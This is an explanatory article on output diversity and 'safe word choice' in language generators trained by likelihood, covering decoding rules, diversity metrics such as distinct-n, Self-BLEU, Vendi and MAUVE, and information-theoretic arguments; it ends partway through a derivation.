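# Output diversity and safe word choice in language generators trained by likelihood

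## What likelihood training is, and what safe word choice looks like

Output diversity is how much a language generator's texts differ from one another and how wide a range of words they use. A language generator is any program that writes text word by word from learned probabilities, including machine translation systems and the large language models behind chatbots. Nearly all of them start with likelihood training, in which developers adjust the program to give the highest possible probability to a large body of human writing. These programs often use more common words than people do, repeat themselves, and give nearly the same answer each time they are asked the same question. Researchers use the term mode collapse when outputs resemble one another more than human texts for the same task would. They disagree about the cause, and much of the disagreement concerns the difference between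 the probabilities a model has learned and the rule that converts those probabilities into text.

### Word probabilities and how training fits them

A language model takes the words so far and returns a probability for every word that could come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the prefix "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut down to four words, their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The probability of a longer text follows by multiplication:

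$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

In the continuation "all the fish", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44. After "all", it gives "the" 0.77 in the textbook's example. If it then gives "fish" 0.5, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.5, or about 0.17.

Likelihood training pushes such products up for the texts in the training data. In practice developers minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next:

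$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

For "all the fish" the three terms, in natural logarithms, are 0.82, 0.26 and 0.69, and their average is 0.59. If training raised the probability of "fish" to 0.9, its term would drop to 0.11 and the average to 0.40. But the probabilities at each step add up to 1, so raising "fish" lowers other words, and some training texts continue the same prefix with those words. Over the whole body of text, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in which words follow the prefix (the proof uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another). If "all" follows 44 out of 100 occurrences of a prefix, the loss is lowest for a model that gives "all" a probability of 0.44, and much higher for one that gives it 1.

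During training, the model always receives the true preceding words, even where it gave a different word the highest probability. When it generates text, it receives only its own earlier output, so an odd word or a repeated phrase becomes part of the context for everything after it.

Neural machine translation uses the same device with one more thing to condition on. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, a survey of the field, writes the probability of a translation *y* of a source sentence *x* as

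$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{J}P(y_j\mid y_1,\dots,y_{j-1},x)$$

The network's encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and its decoder writes the translation from them. The textbook chapter *Machine Translation* calls the decoder "essentially a conditional language model". The training data are pairs of sentences, such as "The green witch arrived" with "Llegó la bruja verde", and the loss is again the cross-entropy over the words of the translation. A source sentence fixes the content and leaves some freedom of wording, whereas a request for a story leaves nearly everything open. A loss of variety will therefore affect mostly vocabulary and phrasing in translations, but also names and plots in stories.

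For a chatbot, likelihood training on general text is only the first stage, which produces the base model. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate why developers train it further with an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Instead of answering, it continued with a similar request about the theory of gravity. Supervised fine-tuning is further likelihood training on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with example answers, with the loss counted only on the answers. In preference tuning, people or judge models compare two answers to the same prompt. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, through reinforcement learning or through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from the compared pairs. Developers now commonly add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such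 as mathematics. Neither preference tuning nor this last stage is designed to match human word frequencies.

### Decoding

Training produces a model distribution, which gives the probability of every possible output for a given input. Decoding is the rule for choosing a text from that distribution. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats decoding as a separate decision, made over the model's probabilities after the model has computed them.

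The simplest rule is greedy choice, which takes the most probable word at every step. It is deterministic, so the same prompt always gives the same text. It can also miss the mode, which is the most probable complete output. *Machine Translation* gives a toy example with two words, "yes" and "ok". The first word is "yes" with probability 0.5 and "ok" with probability 0.4, so greedy choice takes "yes". The best continuation after "yes" has probability 0.4, for a total of 0.20. After "ok", a second "ok" has probability 0.7, for a total of 0.28, so greedy choice misses the most probable text, "ok ok".

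Beam search reduces that risk. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by every word in the vocabulary, calculates the probability of each resulting text, keeps only the most probable few, and repeats until the texts end. With a beam of two, both "yes" and "ok" survive the first step and the search finds "ok ok". In real systems, beam search still can't guarantee finding the most probable text, because there are too many candidates to check. Stahlberg points out that a vocabulary of 32,000 words allows more translations of up to 20 words than there are atoms in the observable universe. Dedicated translation systems still usually use beam search. Developers of conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned it, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026).

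Plain sampling draws each word at random with the probability the model gives it, so "all" follows the example prefix 44 times in 100. Over many draws, it reproduces the model's distribution, including its faults. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) traces the main fault to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of words that are each improbable but together get too much weight. Even if unsuitable words held only 1 per cent of the probability at each step, 87 per cent of 200-word texts would contain at least one.

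Two families of adjustment deal with the tail. Temperature, written τ, rescales the raw scores *u* that the network computes for each word before they become probabilities:

$$P_\tau(w_i)=\frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

This amounts to raising every probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin work it through for the four-word example:

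| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 (plain sampling) | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy choice rather than a search for the mode, because the temperature sharpens the distribution one word at a time. In the toy case above, it would produce "yes yes". Developers mostly find a suitable value by trial, as the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) notes.

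Truncation sampling discards the improbable words, rescales the remaining probabilities and samples from them. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of words. Holtzman and colleagues argued that any fixed number is too small where many words would fit and too large where only one or two would. They introduced nucleus or top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* at 0.9, the set after "So long and thanks for" has three words (0.44 + 0.33 + 0.15 = 0.92). One word later, where "the" has 0.77 and "your" 0.17, it has two. Min-p sampling also varies the number of words, by keeping each word whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top word's.

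Truncation and temperatures below 1 reduce the variety in the model distribution. A temperature above 1 adds variety, but it does not favor good words over bad ones. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) describes repetitive phrases when diversity is too low, and grammatical errors, nonsense and even switches of language when it is too high. None of these settings alters the model itself; *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that temperature "does not change what the model knows".

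### What the loss of variety looks like

The mildest symptom of safe word choice is that the generator always picks the most common synonym. If half of all writers complete "It was a very … decision" with "hard", 40 per cent with "difficult" and 10 per cent with "tough", a model that has learned these proportions perfectly will reproduce them under plain sampling. Greedy decoding will write "hard" every time. A temperature of 0.5 gives roughly 60, 38 and 2 per cent, so "tough" loses three quarters of its share while "hard" gains about a fifth. Anyone who read only the greedy texts would wrongly conclude that the model had a single word for the idea. But the greedy texts would look the same if training had gone badly and the model gave "hard" a probability of 0.98. Output from one decoding rule is therefore not enough to determine whether the lack of variety comes from the model or from the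 decoding.

In dialogue, the safe choice can be a whole reply. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) describes a system trained on film subtitles whose top-ranked answer to "what is your name?" was "I don't know." Longer texts can fall into loops. Holtzman and colleagues showed that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, continued a news item about unicorns by repeating "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México" when it used beam search.

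Current models seldom fail so visibly. Their sameness is noticeable only when someone asks for the same thing many times, and story after story opens with the same heroine. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) identifies Elara as the characteristic name for Google's Gemma models and Elias for some others. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined 1.1 million poems by 16 models and found that they relied heavily on a small stock of words, introductory phrases and rhyming pairs, although every model also had a long tail of rarer material.

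These symptoms concern different things, and "diversity" has at least three senses in the literature:

- Diversity within one text is the variety of words and phrases inside a single output. The looping unicorn story lacks it.
- Diversity between outputs for one prompt is how much repeated answers to the same request differ. Greedy choice reduces it to zero, however rich each text may be.
- Diversity across a whole body of output is the range that a model covers over many prompts. A model could offer ten quite different plots for every request and still call the heroine Elara in most of them.

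Outputs can vary in wording (lexical diversity) or in meaning (semantic diversity). Li and colleagues found that one technique for varying replies changed "I don't know" to "I haven't a clue", which increased only lexical diversity.

Measured diversity also depends on what models are compared with. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, cites a study that found lower lexical diversity in instruction-tuned models than in the previous generation. *SlopBench* itself compared models with human writing and found every model more diverse than its human reference. Both results can be true, but the claim that "models are less diverse" would fit only the first.

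Researchers have proposed four main causes of safe word choice. Li and colleagues attribute it to the training objective, because stock replies are frequent in conversational data and maximising likelihood gives them a high probability. Holtzman and colleagues attribute blandness and loops to decoding rules that search for the most probable text. The third proposed cause is the fine-tuning data, whose example answers may share a style and format that the model learns to reproduce. The fourth is human preference, since raters may favour familiar-sounding text (a tendency known as typicality bias), which would lead preference tuning to reward the most typical answer.

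## How the diversity of generated text is measured

Testing any of these four explanations requires a measure of diversity, and researchers have not agreed on one. Some measures count repeated words or phrases, others compare the meanings of whole outputs, and a few compare the distribution of machine-written text with that of human-written text. The same texts can score high on one measure and low on another.

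### Words within a text

The simplest measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text, *V*, divided by the total number of words, *N*:

$$\text{TTR}=\frac{V}{N}$$

The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. The ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words repeat and new ones appear less often. In *Lost in Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019) calculated it for two random samples of the same human French translations of European Parliament debates. The sample of about 500,000 sentences had 5.7 different words per 1,000, and the sample of about 1.5 million had 2.9. The lower ratio reflects the larger sample's size rather than less varied word choice by the translators.

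Yule's I also takes account of how evenly a writer uses the words. If *f* is the number of times each word occurs, a common version is

$$I=\frac{V^2}{\sum_i f_i^2-V}$$

This version of Yule's I is more sensitive to text length than the type-token ratio, although researchers often describe Yule's I as less sensitive. For a long text, it is roughly the square of the type-token ratio divided by the chance that two words picked at random from the text are the same. Because that chance hardly changes with length, Yule's I varies roughly with the square of the ratio. In the two French samples, it differs by a factor of 3.6, against 1.9 for the plain ratio. Replacing *V* with *N* gives the inverse of Yule's original constant, K, which is much steadier.

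MTLD (the measure of textual lexical diversity) avoids the problem by working through the text in order. It follows the type-token ratio from the first word until the ratio drops to a threshold, then starts again at the next word:

$$\text{MTLD}=\frac{N}{\text{number of runs}}$$

The threshold is a convention, and *Machine Translationese* (Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam, 2021) uses 0.72. The French samples score 127 and 124, so length makes little difference to the score. But MTLD restarts its word count with each run, so it can't detect a writer who uses the same few hundred words in every chapter.

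All three measures treat a rare word and a common one alike. The lexical frequency profile doesn't, which makes it the most direct measure of safe word choice. Its main figure is the share of a text made up of the 1,000 commonest words:

$$\text{LFP}_{1000}=\frac{\text{occurrences of the 1,000 commonest words}}{N}$$

A frequency profile shows how a text's words divide into three bands: the 1,000 most common words, the next 1,000, and all others. Language teachers first used it to assess learners, whose share of common words falls as they improve. In the English parliamentary text that *Machine Translationese* examined, the three bands hold 80.8, 7.1 and 12.1 per cent of the words. Machine translations had a larger first band than the original text in every language tested. The result depends on the word list, and a list drawn from newspapers would count many ordinary medical terms as rare.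 Vanmassenhove and her co-authors therefore built their lists from the systems' own training data. The bands are also coarse, so replacing one very common word with another leaves the profile unchanged.

### Repeated phrases

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words. Distinct-n, which Li and colleagues introduced in their work on dull dialogue replies, extends the type-token ratio to such sequences and usually pools several outputs:

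$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

It catches repeated formulas that single-word counts miss, but it also falls with length. The expectation-adjusted version (EAD) tries to correct for this. As *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) defines it, EAD divides the number of different n-grams, *D*, by the number that *C* random draws would produce from *M* equally likely possibilities:

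$$\text{EAD-}n=\frac{D}{M\left[1-\left(\frac{M-1}{M}\right)^{C}\right]},\qquad M=(\text{vocabulary size})^n$$

The correction is weak because it assumes that all words are equally likely, which is far from true of real text. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula gives an expected 990 different words in a text of 1,000, far more than ordinary prose contains. There are 2.5 billion possible word pairs, so the expected number of repeated pairs in a short text is practically zero, and EAD-2 is almost identical to distinct-2.

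Self-BLEU borrows a score from machine translation. BLEU measures how many of a text's n-grams, usually up to length four, also occur in a reference text. Self-BLEU uses a model's other outputs as the references and averages over all *m* outputs:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{BLEU}\big(y_i;\ \{y_j\}_{j\neq i}\big)$$

A high Self-BLEU score means low diversity, although some papers report one minus the score. Self-BLEU is good at finding outputs that share whole phrases, and it has little relation to output length. However, it is slow to compute and treats a paraphrase as entirely new text.

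### Sets of outputs

To compare meanings, researchers usually turn each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way. Mean embedding distance averages one minus the cosine over all pairs of *n* outputs:

$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

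Embedding distance detects paraphrases that n-gram measures miss. But a distance of 0.2 means nothing by itself, because its size depends on the embedding model and the kind of text. Some embedding models also process only the beginning of a long output.

Contradiction scores use an inference model, which estimates whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A simple version averages the probability of contradiction over ordered pairs:

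$$D_{\text{contr}}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}P(\text{contradiction}\mid y_i,y_j)$$

This measure suits questions whose answers can contradict each other. It suits fiction less well, because a story about a lighthouse doesn't contradict a story about a bakery. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) did not apply the measure to programming tasks, because inference between two pieces of code has no clear meaning.

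The Vendi score converts similarities into an effective number of different outputs. It starts from a table *K* of the similarities between every pair, with 1 for each output compared with itself. If λ are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n* (numbers that show how far the table breaks up into separate groups), then

$$\text{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

Four identical outputs score 1, and four outputs with no similarity score 4. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, and a score of 1.4. The score cannot exceed the number of outputs, so a score from 10 outputs is not comparable with one from 100. Any errors in the similarities also affect the score.

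Collision probability gives an effective number more directly. If *p(y)* is the probability of output *y* for a given prompt, the chance that two independent outputs are the same is

$$C=\sum_y p(y)^2,\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{C}$$

For the writers who choose "hard", "difficult" and "tough" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, *C* is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42, and the effective number of words is 2.4. The effective number drops to 2.0 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 1 under greedy decoding. Because *C* squares each probability, rare outputs barely affect it. "Tough" contributes only 0.01 of the 0.42, so a model could lose many unusual answers with little effect on the score. *C* is also hard to apply to long texts, because two stories almost never match word for word. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) therefore generalises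 *C* to the expected similarity of two outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure again depends on what counts as similar.

### A worked example

Suppose that two programs each answer the question "How was the film?" four times, always in four words.

The first program answers "It bored me thoroughly", "I found it dull", "Rather tedious, honestly speaking" and "A deeply tiresome picture". Only "it" occurs twice in these 16 words, so distinct-1 is 15/16, or 0.94. Each answer contains three pairs of neighbouring words. All 12 pairs are different, so distinct-2 is 1.

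The second program produces "The film was dull", "The film was brilliant", "The film was frightening" and "The film was short". It uses seven different words out of 16, for a distinct-1 of 0.44. It uses six different pairs of adjacent words out of 12 ("the film", "film was" and four that begin with "was"), for a distinct-2 of 0.5.

To compute the effective number of meanings, let *p* be the share of answers with each meaning. The first program has one meaning with a share of 1, so *C* is 1 and the effective number is 1. The second has four meanings, each with a share of 1/4, so *C* is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 and the effective number is 4.

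| Answers | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Effective number of meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different words | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Different meanings, similar words | 0.44 | 0.50 | 4 |

The first program scores about twice as high as the second on the phrase counts, but only a quarter as high on the count of meanings. All these counts are correct. Someone who wanted varied prose would prefer the first program, while someone collecting opinions would prefer the second. In real models too, fine-tuning can raise lexical diversity while lowering semantic diversity.

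### Length and the human baseline

Every answer in the example has four words, but real outputs vary in length. Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, examined how much length distorts the scores. They had six models summarise 500 news articles from each of two collections, then applied the common measures to the summaries and to human-written text. They also added the compression ratio, which is very quick to compute. It is the size of all the outputs joined together, divided by their size after an ordinary file-compression program is applied. Such programs work by removing repetition, so a high ratio means low diversity.

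The figures below cover one of the two collections. They show the compression ratio for the full texts and for the same texts after the researchers cut each one to the length of the shortest text for the same article.

| Source | Average words | Ratio, full text | Ratio, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full news articles | 452 | 2.62 | 2.27 |
| First three sentences of the articles | 76 | 2.37 | 2.27 |
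| Human summaries | 52 | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| StableLM | 133 | 2.72 | 2.39 |
| Llama-2 | 107 | 2.54 | 2.96 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 2.36 | 2.29 |

Journalists' articles appear more repetitive than GPT-4's summaries when full texts are compared, but less repetitive when all texts are cut to the same length. Llama-2 then becomes the most repetitive source, possibly because its summaries begin alike and the cut leaves mostly beginnings. Cutting also hides whatever happens later in a text, and researchers must recalculate every score whenever they add a source with shorter outputs.

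Shaib and colleagues recommend always reporting length together with four scores that overlap little: the compression ratio, the same ratio for sequences of parts of speech (which reveals repeated sentence patterns), the repetition of long n-grams across outputs, and Self-BLEU. They counted it in a measure's favour if journalists' writing scored as more diverse than models' output, and they didn't collect human judgments of diversity. It is reasonable to expect journalists to be more diverse, but because that expectation helped to select the scores, they are weaker evidence that models are less diverse than people.

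Even at equal length, a score says little without a human baseline. People asked for the capital of France should all give the same answer, and a collision probability near 1 would be no fault in a model. If a thousand people asked for a story opening gave the same one, something would be wrong. Skobelev and colleagues therefore divide the model's collision probability by the human one for the same prompt:

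$$R=\frac{C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{human}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the model varies as much as people do, and a value of 2 means that it has half as many effective choices as they do. In the example of "hard", "difficult" and "tough", the ratio at a temperature of 0.5 is 0.50/0.42, or about 1.2. The ratio can fall below 1. On programming problems, four models that Skobelev and colleagues tested had typical ratios between 0.74 and 1.64 before further training, so at least one varied more than the human programmers.

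A comparison of diversity between human and generated texts is fair only if all the texts answer the same prompt, since texts about different subjects will differ for that reason alone. The two samples should also have the same number of texts and similar lengths, and researchers should state the decoding settings.

### Comparing whole distributions

The oldest way to compare a model with human writing as a whole is perplexity, the exponential of the model's cross-entropy on human text it has not seen. A dialogue model that could only reply "I don't know" would have infinite perplexity on text containing any other reply. But a model that chose every word at random would also score very badly, even though its output would be highly varied. Perplexity also does not depend on the decoding method, so it cannot detect variety lost during decoding.

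MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares the texts themselves. A language model turns each text in a large human collection and a large machine collection into an embedding, and a clustering program sorts all the embeddings into groups. The share of human texts in each group forms one distribution, *P*, and the share of machine texts forms another, *Q*. MAUVE then measures how far each lies from mixtures of the two, *R* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q*, using the KL divergence. As λ moves from 0 to 1, the points

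$$\Big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)},\ e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)}\Big)$$

trace a curve (*c* is a fixed scaling constant). The score is the area under it, which is 1 when the distributions match and close to 0 when they hardly overlap. The first coordinate falls when the machine writes things that people don't, and the second falls when it fails to write things that people do.

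A low MAUVE score may reflect nonsense, lost variety or both, because the score combines the two faults into a single area. MAUVE also can't detect repeated answers to the same prompt if the collection of generated text contains only one output per prompt.

MAUVE scores also depend heavily on the embeddings used to compute them. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones in paragraphs of about 256 tokens. With MAUVE's default embeddings, from GPT-2, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.95 when the random tokens were at the start, to 0.90 when they were in the middle, and to 0.005 when they were at the end. The default embedding comes from the last token, and GPT-2 attends mainly to nearby text. With embeddings from another model, RoBERTa, the score fell to 0.10 or less wherever the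 random tokens were.

### Tests against human judgment

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) is still the most careful test of whether diversity scores measure what people mean by diversity. Tevet and Berant produced sets of story endings, replies to online comments and continuations of three-word prompts with controlled levels of diversity, then checked how well each measure recovered those levels.

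In the first test, which controlled temperature, models generated sets of ten outputs at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. In the second, which controlled meaning, crowd workers wrote five responses with content as different as possible, then picked one and rephrased it five times. This gave 200 sets per task, half with varied content and half with varied wording only. Other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would mean that a measure ordered the sets exactly as the controlled variable (temperature or meaning) did.

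| Measure | Test | Story endings | Replies | Short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | Temperature | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Sentence embeddings | Temperature | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Human ratings | Temperature | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Distinct-n | Content | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence embeddings | Content | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | Content | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n tracked temperature better than human raters did, but was much worse at detecting differences in content. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes wording rather than meaning. A higher distinct-n at a higher temperature may therefore reflect only more paraphrasing. Embedding-based metrics detected differences in content better than distinct-n but not as well as human raters, at least with the embedding models of 2020.

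Human ratings have weaknesses too. In pilot trials, people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor quality and struggled with sets of more than ten responses. The final questionnaire therefore included a separate question about quality and instructions to ignore quality when judging diversity. The bias may persist in recent work. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated each set of five stories, and one training method did relatively worse in their ratings than on the automatic measure. The paper suggests that poor stories lowered the diversity ratings. Some researchers now count only differences between acceptable outputs.

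Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, compared 12 measures on sets of short sentences that had to include given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". They used GPT-4o's scores to decide which set in each pair was more diverse, then counted how often each measure agreed. On sentences by GPT-4-turbo, Self-BLEU agreed 48 per cent of the time, no better than chance, while the Vendi score with embeddings agreed 81 per cent of the time. Much of the gap came from sentences deliberately turned into nonsense, on which Self-BLEU agreed only 28 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent on sensible ones. Shuffling the words breaks up shared phrases, which raises the diversity that Self-BLEU measures. Average embedding distance was also higher for nonsensical sentences than for sensible ones.

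The result for sensible sentences is better supported than the result for spoiled ones. Five trained annotators checked 70 pairs, all from the sensible sets, and agreed with GPT-4o 81 per cent of the time. For the spoiled sets, the only standard was the judgement of GPT-4o, which was instructed not to treat nonsense as diversity.

Language models now often replace human raters altogether, but the evidence supporting this practice is mixed. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) compared a model judge with people on 18 prompts and called the results highly correlated. The model and the people preferred the same training method overall, but the 18 published pairs of scores have a correlation of only about 0.4. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) had five model judges score the same 95 sets of ten responses. Their agreement was 0.59 for quality and 0.39 for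 diversity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge used for the paper's main results, rated diversity between 0.6 and 1.2 points higher than the other judges did on a five-point scale.

The same paper compared Gemini's diversity scores with automatic measures on 5,809 sets from three small open models. The scores had a correlation of 0.55 with embedding distance and 0.39 with a measure of shared phrases. Averaging the scores for each combination of model, task and sampling method raised these correlations only to 0.67 and 0.55. Random measurement error can't explain the remaining disagreement, because each measure gave almost the same ranking of the combinations on different halves of the prompts.

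## What theory says about likelihood training and variety

The loss function gives little reason to expect likelihood training itself to reduce variety, because the output of a model that minimised the cross-entropy perfectly would vary exactly as much as the writing it was trained on. Decoding can still produce safe word choices from such a model, and real models fall short of the perfect one in ways that can add or remove variety.

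### What the cross-entropy rewards

Let *p(y)* be the probability that a human writer produces the text *y* for some prompt, and *q(y)* the probability that the model gives it. The average cross-entropy over human texts splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)=\underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)}_{H(p)}+\underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Training cannot change *H(p)*, the entropy, or average unpredictability, of human writing. The KL divergence from the data to the model is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. Training can therefore lower the loss on human writing as a whole only by bringing the model's distribution closer to the human one. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* sets out, the divergence for whole texts is the sum of the divergences at each word, averaged over human contexts.

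The KL divergence can penalise a model much more for nearly omitting a word that people use than for giving probability to words they never use. Suppose that writers choose "start" with probability 0.60, "begin" with 0.25 and "commence" with 0.15. One model gives "commence" only 0.001 and divides the rest between "start" and "begin" in the human proportions. Its divergence is 0.61 nats (the nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). Another model keeps all three words in proportion but gives 15 per cent of its probability to words that nobody would write there. Its divergence is −log 0.85, or 0.16 nats.

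Both models misplace about 15 per cent of their probability, but the divergence is nearly four times as large for the model that underweights a word people use as for the one that adds words they don't. If that model gave "commence" zero probability, its divergence would be infinite. The other model's divergence would stay at 0.16 however absurd the added words were, because the sum weights each text by how often people write it. Swapping *p* and *q* in the formula would reverse the penalties.

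In *Stability as a Liability*, Meng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite, that stable training leads to mode collapse because likelihood training lets a model concentrate on a few of its training texts without raising the loss. Under the likelihood formula, however, neglecting any training text raises the loss. Their theorem proves only that the model concentrates on the whole set of its training texts, which is tiny beside the set of all possible texts. By that definition, a model that reproduced a million different stories in the right proportions would have collapsed. In their experiments, frequent words rose to 100 per cent of the output only when the researchers strengthened a feedback mechanism they had added to the training. With the mechanism off, the share was between 22 and 28 per cent.

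### Why the most probable text is untypical

Suppose that training has succeeded perfectly, and that a text has ten places where the writer chooses independently between "start", "begin" and "commence". The most probable text uses "start" all ten times. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, so plain sampling would produce it about once in 165 texts. Samples use "start" six times on average, and two thirds of them use it five, six or seven times.

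The mode, the all-"start" text, is more probable than any other single text, but there are far more of the others. One text with six uses of "start", two of "begin" and two of "commence" has probability 0.000066, 1/92 of the mode's. But 1,260 texts have that mixture in different orders, and together they are about 14 times as probable as the mode. Greedy choice returns the all-"start" text every time, and so does a successful beam search. Measured by collision probability, this perfect model has about 3,300 effective texts, and searching for the mode reduces them to one, so the safe word choice comes entirely from decoding.

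Information theory describes the same situation with the typical set. The information content of a text is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the entropy is the average information content. In the example, ten choices carry 9.4 nats on average. The text with the six-two-two mixture carries 9.6 nats and the mode only 5.1. For *N* independent choices with an entropy of *H* bits each, the typical set contains the texts whose probability satisfies

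$$2^{-N(H+\varepsilon)}\le P(y)\le 2^{-N(H-\varepsilon)}$$

For any small positive ε, this set holds nearly all of the probability once *N* is large enough, yet the mode can lie outside it. With 100 choices instead of ten, plain sampling would produce the all-"start" text less than once in 10²² texts. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) calls the mode of a translation system "essentially arbitrary" because it holds so little of the probability.

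In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) used this idea to explain why people's ratings of texts rise with probability up to a point and then fall. They hypothesised that text seems human when its information content is close to the entropy. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write stories and BART to summarise news, and generated texts with greedy choice, beam search and several kinds of sampling. Five people rated each of the 200 texts per method and task, and the researchers estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 plain samples.

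Human texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated texts carried much less information, meaning that they were too probable. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher ratings than the rest. (In the ten-choice example, the mode lies about 2.5 standard deviations below the entropy.)

The result for human texts is expected, because they should be about as predictable to a well-fitted model as its own samples. The poor ratings of very probable texts are better evidence for the hypothesis. The study provides little evidence about texts that are too surprising, since fewer than 5 per cent of the rated texts carried more information than the middle range. Meister and her co-authors acknowledge that the theorem about typical sets does not strictly apply to language models. The theorem requires a process that never stops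 and whose statistics stay the same, whereas a language model's texts end and its predictions can depend on everything written so far.

### How far a trained model can drift from human variety

Real training uses a limited sample of text. Skobelev and colleagues asked whether the resulting errors make a model too repetitive or too varied. They imagine training many models in the same way, each on a different random sample from the same source. For a given context, let *pᵢ* be the true probability of word *i*, let *qᵢ* be the probability that one trained model gives it, and let the bias *bᵢ* be the average of *qᵢ* over all the models minus *pᵢ*. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so the average of *qᵢ*² is (*pᵢ* + *bᵢ*)² plus the variance of *qᵢ*. Expanding the square, adding up over all words and subtracting the human collision probability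 gives the average collision gap:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)]-C(p)=\underbrace{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(q_i)}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{2\sum_i p_i b_i}_{\text{alignment}}$$

The variance and the squared bias are never negative, so they can only make the models more repetitive. The alignment term is positive when the models lean towards common words and negative when they lean towards rare ones.

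In the example of the three synonyms, a model that sets its probabilities by counting ten observed choices is right on average, so its bias is zero. But each sample of ten overrepresents some word, and about a fifth of samples don't contain "commence" at all. The average collision probability of such models is 0.50, against 0.445 for the writers, and variance accounts for the whole gap. A model that always gives each synonym a probability of one third has no variance. Its squared bias adds 0.11 and its alignment subtracts 0.22, which leaves a collision probability of 0.33, so it is more varied than the writers.

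Skobelev and colleagues also proved a limit on the size of the gap for any single model:

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

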